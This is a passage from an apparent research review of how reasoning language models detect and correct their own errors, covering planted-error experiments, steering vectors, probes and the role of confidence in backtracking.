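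On GSM8K, the distilled models recovered silently in 55 to 78% of cases and corrected the error within their reasoning in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B behaved quite differently, with 42.7% corrected in words and 20.1% silently. On the harder MATH-500, the distilled models recovered silently in 41 to 59% of cases, while Qwen3-4B corrected 81.9% in words. (The paper gives Qwen3-4B's silent rate there as 10.8% in one place and 5.8% in another.)

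Without planted errors, wrong reasoning seldom led to a right answer. Such silent recovery occurred in 1.9% of the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K traces and at most 0.5% of the other models'. These shares are low partly because they include all traces, most of which ended in a right result and so had no wrong result to recover from. Among traces whose reasoning ended in a wrong result, roughly 5 to 11% still gave a right answer, depending on the model, which is far below the rate for planted errors. The count also excludes errors that a model corrected within its reasoning, because those traces end in a right result.

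### Hidden correction or fresh solution

The paper interprets silent recovery as a "hidden critique ability", by which the model detects the error internally and corrects it without saying so. But although the model doesn't mention the error, it does write out the correct calculation. In the example, its answer contains a complete new solution, including the sum 3 + 4 = 7, as the recomputation explanation predicts.

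The researchers tested two other explanations. The models might have memorized the answers to these public problems, or they might ignore the reasoning and solve the problem again when writing the answer. The table gives the rate of silent recovery on GSM8K in the original test and in five variants.

| | Qwen3-4B | R1 8B | R1 14B | R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20.1% | 55.1% | 77.4% | 74.0% |
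| New problems with changed numbers and names | 48.7% | 68.5% | 71.2% | 71.6% |
| Question hidden | 12.1% | 41.4% | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Answer must begin "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2% | 31.6% | 55.3% | 62.6% |
| Reasoning closed directly after the error | 80.5% | 67.3% | 77.6% | 80.1% |
| One "Wait" added after the error | 3.0% | 21.8% | 31.5% | 30.3% |

The new problems rule out memorized answers fairly convincingly, but the evidence against a fresh solution is much weaker. The question was hidden so that the model would have only the corrupted reasoning to go on. In the printed example, however, this reasoning still includes the 3 eggs Janet eats and the 4 more she uses, so the model can add those numbers again without seeing the question. The phrase "Based on my thinking above" doesn't prevent a fresh solution either, since the model follows it in the example with the facts of the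 problem and the correct sum. It did make the models stick more closely to their reasoning, and on MATH-500 it reduced silent recovery from 58% to 33% in the 14-billion-parameter model.

Closing the reasoning directly after the error forces the model to solve the rest of the problem in its answer. On GSM8K, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy to 80.5%, from about 63% when it could go on reasoning. Recomputation would explain the improvement, since the model had less wrong working in its context to copy. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B recovered in only 8.4% of cases when its reasoning ended at the error, so it evidently needed the extra text on harder problems.

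According to the paper, "Wait" lowered silent recovery on GSM8K because the models then corrected more errors in words. But in the printed example, the 32-billion-parameter model wrote that its result didn't seem right, went over the 16 eggs laid, the 6 used and the 10 sold, and confirmed $20 without rechecking the sum that was wrong. It then gave $18 in its answer.

None of this rules out a hidden error monitor, but silent recovery on easy problems doesn't require one. When the model writes "3 + 4 =" again, 7 is extremely likely to come next. To recover, the model only has to recalculate the sum instead of copying the earlier result.

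### The critique vector

The stronger argument for hidden detection comes from activations. The researchers took 1,000 questions from the GSM8K training set and compared two runs on each. In the clean run, both the reasoning and the answer were right. In the run with a planted error, the reasoning was wrong and the answer was right. They averaged the activations at a given layer over the tokens of the final answer, which gives *h*(*q*) for the clean run on question *q* and *h*′(*q*) for the other. The critique vector at that layer is the average difference over the *N* questions:

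*v* = (1/*N*) Σ [*h*′(*q*) − *h*(*q*)].

A linear probe could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.996 at the best layers. To interpret *v*, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the network's output matrix to show which tokens it makes more likely. These tokens included "Wait", "however" and the Chinese for "but actually" in the 32-billion-parameter model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B.

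The researchers steered the models by adding or subtracting *v* at the layer where this made the largest difference, and behaviour changed in the expected direction. On GSM8K problems with planted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% when they added the vector and fell to just above 50% when they subtracted it. Adding *v* also made the models somewhat better at finding the first wrong step in other people's solutions. On ProcessBench, a set of solutions that human annotators have checked step by step, overall accuracy rose by about 2 to 2.5 percentage points when the researchers added *v* and fell by 1.5 to 4 when they subtracted it. For comparison, they also tried the input embedding of the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects.

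On ordinary problems without planted errors, the gains were small. Several amounted to one problem on the 30-problem AIME, and on GSM8K the 14-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with *v* than without it. The baselines are also puzzling, because Qwen3-4B solved 57.7% of ordinary GSM8K problems without steering in this test, whereas the paper's count of natural traces implies 96%.

The vector *v* is also hard to interpret, because the two kinds of run differ both in whether the model recovered from an error and in whether the context contained corrupted reasoning. If *c* is the effect of the corrupted context on the activations and *r* is the effect of recovery, then *v* is roughly *c* + *r*, and it may be mostly *c*.

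The researchers make two replies. First, they applied the original probe to runs in which the model did not recover, which have *c* but not *r*. The probe classed 64 to 68% of these runs as recovered, compared with over 98% of the runs that had recovered. They call the lower figure close to the 50% of a random classifier and conclude that the probe detects recovery. But chance is the wrong comparison, because the probe hardly ever confused clean runs with recovered ones. If it responded only to recovery, it should have classed nearly all unrecovered runs as clean. It classed about two-thirds of them as recovered, so it must respond largely to the corrupted context.

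The second reply is better. The researchers trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs, all of which contained planted errors. It reached AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH-500, so the two groups differ in something besides *c*. But the activations come from the final-answer tokens, where the recovered runs are writing a right solution that contradicts the reasoning and the unrecovered runs a wrong one that agrees with it. A probe could pick up that contrast even if the model had not detected the error earlier. The researchers also used a different vector for steering.

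The comparison also lacks the control described at the start of this section, GPT-5's opening with the correct sum 3 + 4 = 7. The clean runs contain the model's own correct reasoning instead, so some of *v* may reflect an opening in another model's style. The steering results show that *v* influences whether a model departs from wrong reasoning, but not that the model uses this direction when it recovers unaided.

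### Harder problems, fewer recoveries

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, sorted models' responses to a planted error into bypass, correction and propagation. In bypass, the model ignores the altered step and continues reasoning correctly. In correction, it explicitly notes the inconsistency and recovers. In propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer.

The researchers took problems that a model had solved in at least three steps, altered one step a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. Some alterations changed a number or an operator. Others inserted a confident wrong answer, a statement ruling out the right answer or a claim that contradicted a fact. The problems came from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of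 difficult reasoning tasks). Claude Haiku classified the ambiguous continuations.

| Model | Task | Normal accuracy | Bypass | Correction | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| | MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 55.3% | 79.7% | 7.8% | 12.4% |
| | MMLU | 40.8% | 7.5% | 29.8% | 62.8% |
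| | BIG-Bench Hard | 40.1% | 17.7% | 16.7% | 65.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 38.5% | 83.9% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| | MMLU | 52.4% | 51.3% | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| | BIG-Bench Hard | 20.2% | 41.0% | 42.3% | 16.8% |

For the two non-thinking models, errors propagate more often on tasks the model finds harder. The clearest evidence comes from comparing subjects within MMLU, because the format and the types of alteration stay the same. Gemma's propagation rate ranged from 7.5% on high-school psychology to 53.7% on global facts. Altered numbers propagated in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K but in 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task, and how much a number was changed made almost no difference.

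Jia and Mu attribute 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains to difficulty, and 0.8% to the type of alteration. This probably overstates the contrast, because on the hard arithmetic task, verbal alterations propagated in only 18.6% of cases, 46 percentage points less often than numerical ones. The type of alteration can evidently matter a lot when it bears directly on the calculation.

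The distinction between bypass and correction is also unreliable. When Jia and Mu reworded the judge's instructions, the bypass share among continuations that had not propagated the error ranged from 4% to 89%. Two human annotators agreed almost perfectly and found fewer corrections than the original judge. Propagation rates are more reliable, except on BIG-Bench Hard, where the annotators found a rate of 24% in a random sample, compared with 44% from the automatic labels.

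The distilled model propagated fewer errors than the other two on almost every task, despite its lower accuracy. This may not be a benefit of reasoning training, because Jia and Mu altered the steps that the model writes after it finishes reasoning. If that reasoning was still in the context, the model could have copied the right answer from it. Its results therefore provide little evidence about correction within a trace.

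The effect of difficulty is consistent with both an error monitor and recomputation. A model that cannot work out the right value for a step cannot replace the wrong one, and will also struggle to notice the error. Difficulty helps to explain why thinking models silently recover less often on MATH-500 than on GSM8K.

### Errors in the model's own words

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct an error because they can't or because they don't. Tsui gave 14 non-thinking models the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, for instance that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the wrong answer appears at the start of the model's own reply. The "blind spot" is

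1 − (accuracy after the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy after the error in the user's message).

Tsui's measure is 0% if a model corrects an error equally often in its own text and in the user's message, and 100% if it corrects the error only in the user's message. The average was 64.5% across trivial questions, GSM8K solutions with an inserted error, and solutions containing a language model's real mistakes. A model that corrects an error in the user's message has the knowledge to do so, and Tsui concludes that the models often fail to activate this knowledge for their own text.

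Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its thinking mode switched off, Qwen3-14B was right in 11.7% of cases after an error in its own reply, but in 86.8% when "Wait" was added, about as often as in thinking mode. Thinking models had little or no blind spot. Fine-tuning a non-thinking model on some 5,000 traces, many with corrections, removed about three-quarters of that model's blind spot.

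The placement of the error changes both whose error it appears to be and what would normally come next. An error in the user's message calls for a reply, but a model's own reply would normally end after "The answer is 3". Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker from that of the position in the conversation. "Wait" may therefore work mainly by making the model less likely to stop, so that it calculates again.

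Models also react differently to text in their own style. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025), seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B altered this opening, for example by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5". The model that had written the opening then continued from the altered version. In a second version of the experiment, every model continued from the same altered openings, written by another model.

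QwQ-32B, a thinking model, normally solved 95.2% of GSM8K problems. It recovered in 66.4% of cases when the flawed opening was its own, but in only 24.0% when the opening came from elsewhere. Silver and colleagues noticed that QwQ often didn't start its usual self-checking after an opening in a style unlike its own. The source of the opening hardly affected DeepSeek-R1, which recovered in 89.3% of cases with its own openings and 87.0% with others. Among the non-thinking models, Llama 3.3 70B recovered in over 40% of cases with either kind of opening, and the three smallest models in about 9 to 16%.

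QwQ's result fits the habit explanation in one respect, since the checking appears to depend on the surrounding style. But the checking also helped, because the model recovered far less often without it.

Recovery rates for non-thinking models on GSM8K differ widely between studies, probably in part because researchers plant the errors differently. Gemma-2-9B avoided a wrong answer in 96% of Jia and Mu's continuations, while the larger Gemma 2 27B recovered in only 12 to 16% of those that Silver and colleagues tested. Jia and Mu used only problems that the model had already solved, but this can't explain much of the gap, because Gemma 2 27B normally solves 91% of GSM8K. The kind of alteration is a likelier cause. Changing one number in a step may leave the step's correct result in place, so the model can continue from it, whereas changing a key phrase can turn the problem into a different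 one. In Tsui's test, the solutions had already led to a wrong answer, and Llama-3.1-8B had a blind spot of 97%.

### Planting doubt instead of an error

The opposite design leaves a model's own error in place and plants a sign of doubt after it. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, did this with four non-thinking models. Each model solved mathematics problems in numbered steps and, after every step, gave a percentage confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first wrong step in each failed solution and agreed exactly with a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

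The models' stated confidence was almost useless as an error signal. It still averaged 95 to 100% at the first wrong step, and its AUROC for distinguishing right from wrong steps at the same position in a solution was at most 0.56. This result covers only stated confidence, and probes have found much better information about correctness in other models' activations.

Theron then cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced the confidence ratings with 95%, 50% or 10%, and sampled new continuations. For comparison, Theron also kept the original ratings and added a sentence beginning "Wait" to flag the error in the step. Theron used only problems that the model sometimes solved. The last two columns show how often the model still reached the right answer when Theron altered the ratings after a *correct* step.

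| Model | Error, original rating | Error, 95% | Error, 10% | Error, "Wait" | No error, 95% | No error, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.4% | 21.2% | 27.5% | 37.0% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 35.2% | 81.8% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.6% | 4.7% | 8.4% | 13.3% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| Phi-4 (14.7B) | 3.0% | 2.0% | 24.5% | 43.0% | 93.8% | 75.7% |

A confidence rating of 10% increased correction in every model, even though it contains no information about what went wrong. Telling the models to re-examine earlier steps when confidence was below 50% increased correction further in all four, to 38.5% in Phi-4. But the same rating also led models to abandon sound reasoning. With that instruction, Llama backtracked in 91.7% of continuations from correct steps, and only 53.4% still ended in the right answer.

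Planted doubt helps overall only if it follows real errors often enough. If it raises accuracy by *g* after errors and lowers it by *d* after correct steps, it raises overall accuracy only when more than *d*/(*g* + *d*) of the flagged steps are errors. For Llama without the extra instruction, this threshold is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0), or 56%. For the other models, it is between 36% and 67%.

This is some evidence for the confidence explanation, because low confidence triggers a re-examination whether or not there is an error. But the low confidence here is a number written in the text, which may not have the same effect as an internal state. Theron's experiment also shows that deciding to revise often doesn't lead to a successful repair. Even when told that a particular step was wrong, no model reached the right answer in more than 43% of continuations.

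### Disturbing the activations

Researchers can also disturb a model by steering its activations instead of editing its text. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, did this to push models off topic. They chose the steering vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. While the model answered a question, they amplified a feature unrelated to that question.

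Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a thinking model, sometimes corrected itself when steered off topic. When the researchers asked it how to calculate probabilities and amplified a feature for body positions, it began to write about standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability, although the steering was still active. It restarted in 7.4% of steered responses, and in 3.8% the last attempt was better than the first. Four smaller models did this in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of the 7,892 responses contained a restart.

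McKenzie and colleagues looked for features involved in the restarts by comparing responses paired with their own questions and the same responses paired with the wrong ones. They selected 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these to zero reduced the rate of restarts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%, while ablating random features of similar activity did not reduce successful restarts. The 26 features therefore contribute to the behaviour but account for only part of it. Only about half of them were more active on off-topic text, and the researchers do not claim to have found a clean monitoring circuit.

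Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, even without interference with the model's activations. The researchers gave an unsteered copy the first part of a steered, off-topic response and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in the matching test. About 95% of the unsteered copy's corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. This is compatible with an error monitor that reads the text, which is also the only kind that could respond to a planted 398.

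It is harder to explain why the model stays on topic after correcting itself. With steering still on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 for relevance when the model had no opening text, 30.4 after an on-topic opening and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Recent on-topic text accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The wording of the correction might account for the rest, or correcting may engage another process in the network.

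### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Thinking models recover from planted errors far more often than from their own. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter distilled model recovered silently from 74% of planted errors but from only about 9% of its own. Models may treat the two kinds of error differently, but a selection effect could produce the same gap. Researchers plant errors in every problem, while models make their own errors mostly on problems they find hard.

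Suppose a model is given 900 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It gets a certain step wrong in 0.1% of attempts on the easy problems and 30% on the hard ones. It recovers from 80% of errors on easy problems and 10% on hard ones, whether the errors are planted or its own. If a researcher plants one error in each problem, the model recovers in 73% of cases. If it attempts each problem once with no planted error, it makes about 31 errors, 30 of them on hard problems, and recovers from 12% of them. These numbers are invented, but the resulting recovery rates are close to the observed ones, even though the model handles both kinds of error the same way.

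Planted errors also tend to be improbable. A competent model would almost never write 3 + 4 = 6, so the 6 is a surprising token in its context. A model gives substantial probability to the errors it makes itself, and they may look just as plausible when it rereads them. A signal that responds to planted errors could therefore be detecting surprising text and miss most real errors. The earlier finding by Kou and colleagues, that "wait" follows planted errors about three times as often as matched correct passages, shows that planted errors have an effect, but not that natural errors would have the same effect.

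Planted errors aren't always easier to correct than a model's own. Silver and colleagues suspected that theirs made recovery artificially simple, yet QwQ did much worse with openings from another model. Most of these studies plant slips in arithmetic or copying, which differ from mistakes caused by a wrong approach or a gap in knowledge. Jia and Mu call their alterations "non-naturalistic by design" and defend them as representing situations in which wrong text does come from outside the model, such as a faulty tool output.

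Tsui tested for the blind spot using errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught 4.3 to 10.8% of them. For the rest, it is unclear whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge or failed to use it. Tsui therefore describes the 64.5% figure as a property of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail in practice.

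Silver and colleagues propose a more realistic method: planting wrong continuations that the model itself gives a high probability. Theron's design instead uses each model's own first error on problems that it can sometimes solve, which also removes much of the selection effect. The four models tested, none of them a thinking model, reached the right answer in 3 to 21% of cases when they continued from such an error with their original ratings.

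## Experiments that alter the model's internal signals

Planting an error changes the text, and therefore every activation the network computes from it afterwards. To find out which activations matter, researchers can leave the text alone and change the activations directly. These experiments can test whether an internal signal causes backtracking and, separately, whether backtracking causes right answers. A signal might reliably make a model write "Wait" and check its work while the checking changes almost no final answers, so an experiment has to measure both backtracking and final answers to address both questions.

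### Steering a model into backtracking

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues, examines what triggers self-correction. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 tasks in ten categories, from formal logic to open-ended problem solving. They collected reasoning traces from three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. GPT-4o divided each trace into passages and labelled them, for example as deduction, uncertainty or backtracking. A passage counted as backtracking if the model decided to change its approach.

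For each behaviour and each layer, the researchers computed a candidate steering vector:

*v* = (average activation in passages with the behaviour) − (average activation over all traces).

The first average included the token just before each passage, when the next word had not yet been chosen. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding *v* at each layer would change the probabilities of the next token. They used attribution patching, which estimates the change from the network's gradients and avoids a separate run for every vector and layer. The estimated effect peaked in the middle layers. They excluded early layers in which the vectors closely resembled the network's representations of particular words.

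On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking vector, a single direction in the models' activations, increased the share of tokens that GPT-4o labelled as backtracking, and subtracting it reduced that share.

It is less clear what the direction represents. The researchers scaled each vector to the average length of an activation, so steering at full strength adds a vector about as large as the activation itself. This may have effects that the model's ordinary activations never have. The researchers also averaged over tokens inside the backtracking passages, so *v* may partly encode the wording of those passages. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) offers some evidence against that reading. It studied a related direction taken from a base model and found that token-level attributes did not trivially explain the direction's effect.

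The vector also may not be specific to errors. In an annotated example from Venhoff and colleagues, the model is solving a riddle about something with cities but no houses. The passage labelled as backtracking begins "Wait, perhaps" and suggests something that displays cities, which leads towards the answer, a map. The model had made an unsuccessful guess, but no error. The vectors for backtracking and uncertainty also pointed in moderately similar directions, as we would expect if the confidence explanation were right, although the researchers regard the two as different mechanisms. They measured how often the models backtracked, not how often they were right, so their results don't show whether backtracking is useful.

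### A direction that responds to errors

A vector fitted to errors would be better evidence for an error monitor than one fitted to backtracking. In a short exploratory project, a researcher looked for such a vector in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of DeepSeek-R1. The researcher cut traces on mathematics problems about halfway through, made a copy of each, and changed the last number in the copy. The two versions of each trace differed only in that number, a control that the critique-vector study lacked.

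The researcher then compared the network's next-token scores for words such as "Wait", "But" and "Actually", and kept the 44% of roughly 49,000 pairs in which the altered number clearly raised these scores. Copying the layer 20 activations from the altered run into the unaltered one reproduced most of the increase. Copying only their component along one direction, the average difference between altered and unaltered runs, also reproduced most of it.

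When the researcher held this component at a low value during generation, the model carried on past mistakes, such as the statement that the capital of France is Tokyo. At a high value, the model began to correct text that contained no mistake. The component was high on the altered number, before the model had written any correction. It was also high on some of the model's own errors that the model never corrected in the trace.

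This is close to what the error-monitor explanation predicts, and it would also explain how a model can detect an error and still not revise it. But the evidence is thin, because it comes from one model and the steering results are examples without a success rate. The researcher selected pairs by their effect on "Wait" and similar words, which favours finding a direction that simply promotes those words. Some evidence against that interpretation is that most of the direction's effect ran through later components of the network rather than straight to the output. The direction could equally reflect surprise at an improbable number, or a drop in confidence. The researcher did not measure how often the signal appeared without an error, or whether suppressing it lowered accuracy over a set of problems.

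### An error signal and four failed interventions

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, by Aojie Yuan and colleagues, reaches a much more negative conclusion. The researchers fitted a linear probe on 100 mathematics problems to predict, from the activations at the last token of each complete trace, whether the final answer was wrong. On 200 other problems, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.74 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.85 for the distilled 7B version of DeepSeek-R1, the only thinking model in the study.

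The text gave little sign of this. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating out of 5, wrong traces averaged 4.55 and right ones 4.87. For Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first reasoning step alone had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally and conceal them.

A signal present from the first step may again reflect only how hard the problem is. To test this, the researchers sampled five traces on each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong traces on the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong traces had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. The gap was between 0.55 and 0.69 standard deviations in three of the non-thinking models, but only 0.13 in a fourth, Qwen2.5-14B.

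The control failed for the thinking model. Only 14 problems had both right and wrong traces, and on these problems the wrong traces scored slightly lower (by 0.30 standard deviations, *p* = 0.45). With so few problems, the test would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation more than half the time. The thinking model may still have an error signal, but the only evidence for one comes from comparisons between problems, where difficulty could account for it.

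The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve answers. They tested this only on the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, not on the thinking model. The table gives accuracy with and without each intervention.

| Intervention | 3B, without | 3B, with | 7B, without | 7B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the error direction | 53% | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| Reverse the error direction strongly | 53% | 47% | 60% | 64% |
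| Pick the trace with the lowest error score out of 12, instead of a random one | 56% | 62% | 72% | 70% |
| Ask for a revision of every trace | 60% | 57% | 70% | 67% |
| Ask for a revision of wrong traces only | 60% | 61% | 70% | 71% |
| Replace activations with those from a right trace | 65% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| Mix the two sets of activations equally | 65% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Subtract the error direction, same problems | 65% | 65% | 33% | 47% |

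The claim that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal" is based on these results. Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can detect a fever but can't cure it.

### What the failures can show

Two of the four interventions don't alter the signal. Picking the trace with the lowest error score only tests how well the probe can tell right traces from wrong ones on the same problem. The 7B model produced at least one right answer in 12 traces on 91% of problems, but the probe's choice was no better than a random one. This failure suggests that much of the probe's success comes from separating easy problems from hard ones, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the signal.

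Asking a model to revise a trace tests whether it can repair its errors. Accuracy rose by one percentage point even when the researchers requested revisions only of traces they knew to be wrong. These two models evidently couldn't fix most of their errors when asked, and a better error detector would not have changed that.

Activation patching does intervene on the network, and the researchers call it the strongest test. They took problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, and copied activations from a right trace into a new generation. But two traces on the same problem soon diverge in wording. In the pencil problem, one trace might be halfway through 17 × 20 while the other is subtracting the 60 pencils. The activation at that token carries the current number, the grammar of the sentence and much else besides any error signal, and copying it replaces all of this.

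The results suggest that the intervention broke the model's computation. Replacing the activations completely left the 3B model with 35% accuracy, but an equal mixture of the two sets reduced it to zero. If the donor activations had merely lacked a useful error signal, mixing them in shouldn't have been so much worse than a full replacement. It is more likely that the later layers can't process a mixture of two unrelated states.

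Subtracting only the error direction, a narrower edit, left the 3B model's accuracy at 65% and raised the 7B model's from 33% to 47%. The 7B percentages could come from as few as 15 traces, with 5 correct before the edit and 7 after, so the improvement may well be chance. Even so, this result doesn't support the claim that every intervention failed.

*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) avoids the mismatch between traces by using a single trace that the model wrote itself. The method finds points where the model's predictions are uncertain or shift abruptly, and at those points it blocks information from selected earlier passages without changing the text. Blocking can also disturb the network, but the remaining activations still belong to the same trace.

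The more basic problem is that Yuan and colleagues measured whether removing the error direction improved reasoning. If the error-monitor explanation is right, removing the direction should make the model miss more errors, because the signal that follows 398 makes the model go back and recalculate. Non-thinking models also seldom backtrack, so they might register an error without having learned to act on it. Testing the explanation would require strengthening or removing the signal in a thinking model and counting both the backtracks and the successful corrections. The study shows that deleting one direction doesn't repair the reasoning of two small non-thinking models, but it provides almost no evidence on what makes a thinking model backtrack.

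### Confidence as the trigger

Cheng and colleagues studied how thinking models decide whether to stop reasoning or continue. They tested Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1, all open models with 32 billion parameters, on five problem sets covering mathematics, science and general knowledge. They examined answer proposals, which are sentences where the model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop reasoning.

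Depending on the model, 84 to 89% of traces kept repeating a single answer. The next word was "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or something similar more than half the time after a proposal in the middle of a trace, but less than 2% of the time after the last proposal. The probability of such a word is therefore a rough measure of whether the model is about to go on.

To find a signal for confidence, the researchers added a sentence after each proposal: "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". For each proposal, they averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and then split the proposals at the median into high- and low-confidence groups. They measured activations at the end of the added sentence. The confidence direction is the average activation for the high-confidence group minus the average for the low-confidence group. For comparison, they fitted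 a commitment direction directly to the choice between stopping and continuing. It is the average activation at final proposals minus the average at earlier ones.

The researchers then removed the added sentence and steered the models at the last token of a proposal. Subtracting the confidence direction raised the probability of a backtracking word by 36 to 42 percentage points, and adding it lowered the probability by 22 to 34 points. These effects were about as large as those of the commitment direction, although the researchers had fitted the confidence direction to a different task at a different place in the text.

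The reverse transfer failed. Between its negative and positive settings, the commitment direction moved stated confidence by only 0.6 to 1.2 points on the ten-point scale, while the confidence direction moved it by 4.3 to 6.1 points. Near the layers that worked best, the two directions were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03.

This asymmetry may arise because confidence comes earlier in the computation and influences the decision, whereas the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. If so, steering along the commitment direction should not change confidence. The paper's evidence on which tokens each direction promotes or suppresses fits this interpretation. The confidence direction affects tokens such as "flawless" and "questionable", while the commitment direction affects words such as "However" and "But", and in Olmo 3 the marker that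 ends the reasoning.

Confidence rises over the course of a trace, so the direction might only encode how far along the model is. To test this, the researchers built a second version from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions. This removed 83% of the difference in position and kept 89% of the effect on backtracking. To check whether the direction did more than represent the model's next word, they also fitted a direction to the probability of backtracking itself. That direction steered backtracking better but had little effect on stated confidence.

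Cheng and colleagues also compared steering with changes to the text similar to Theron's planted confidence ratings. When a model had proposed an answer and was about to question it, they added a sentence expressing confidence in that answer. This made the models end their reasoning within the next 128 tokens more often than steering a single token did. But a neutral sentence that repeated the answer produced about 40 to 65% of the increase. Models may therefore stop partly because the answer has just been stated twice.

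The evidence that models use this direction without steering is mixed. In Olmo 3 and Qwen 3, unsteered activations lay further along it at proposals where the model stopped, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model, the correlation was zero, although the activations did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word. Stated confidence predicted stopping less well, with an average correlation of 0.22 within traces. Some traces ended with the model remarking on how much time it had spent and settling for an answer. The researchers suggest that high confidence may be sufficient but not necessary to end a trace.

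These results are the best evidence so far for the confidence explanation, at least for what happens after a model has an answer. They don't rule out an error monitor, because the experiment varied confidence directly and didn't test whether errors are what normally lowers it.

### What changes when confidence changes

A shift in the next word might have no lasting effect, so Cheng and colleagues also kept steering while the models wrote the rest of their traces. The table shows results at the steering strengths they selected for each model. The figures for length and number of proposals are changes from the unsteered continuation and cover only proposals in the middle of a trace. The accuracy figures, in percentage points, also cover final proposals.

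| Model | Confidence | Length (tokens) | Further proposals | Accuracy | Wrong proposals corrected | Right proposals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | lowered | +3,472 | +6.0 | +0.2 | 18% | 9% |
| | unchanged | | | | 16% | 7% |
| | raised | −1,906 | −6.2 | −0.6 | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen 3 | lowered | +2,183 | +4.9 | −0.7 | 18% | 13% |
| | unchanged | | | | 16% | 12% |
| | raised | −618 | −2.0 | −0.6 | 15% | 12% |
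| Distilled R1 | lowered | +1,877 | +3.3 | −1.2 | 19% | 13% |
| | unchanged | | | | 17% | 9% |
| | raised | −1,446 | −4.4 | 0.0 | 14% | 6% |

Averaged over the three models, raising confidence removed about four proposals and 1,300 tokens per continuation, and lowering it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it close to its original value. When they doubled the negative strength for Qwen 3, accuracy fell by 41 points and the continuations grew by thousands of tokens, with many presumably never reaching an answer.

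The last two columns better show whether backtracking helps, because they cover proposals where the outcome was in some doubt. A wrong proposal counted only if the model reached the right answer elsewhere in that trace or in another trace on the same problem, and a right proposal counted only if the model reached a wrong answer in one of those places. Across the three models, raising confidence reduced corrections of wrong proposals from 16.3% to 13.0% and losses of right ones from 8.9% to 6.9%. Lowering confidence increased both.

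This pattern suggests that further checking corrects some wrong answers but spoils about as many right ones, so it could contribute to self-correction even if overall accuracy stays the same. However, corrections fell by only 24 out of 744 continuations, and the 744 started from only 186 different proposals, so the fall could be chance. Steering also continued throughout the rest of the trace and may have affected the reasoning in ways other than changing the amount of backtracking.

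Weak positive steering from the first token shortened traces by 8 to 20% and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Only the largest fall, in Olmo 3, was clearly distinguishable from zero. Waiting for 5,000 tokens before steering recovered most of the lost accuracy but at least halved the reduction in length. The researchers suspect that early confidence does harm at steps where backtracking would have been useful. Khullar and Panda's results in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* also suggest that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that traces contain more than the minimum needed and can be compressed by targeting internal directions linked to inefficiency.

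### Half the backtracking, the same accuracy

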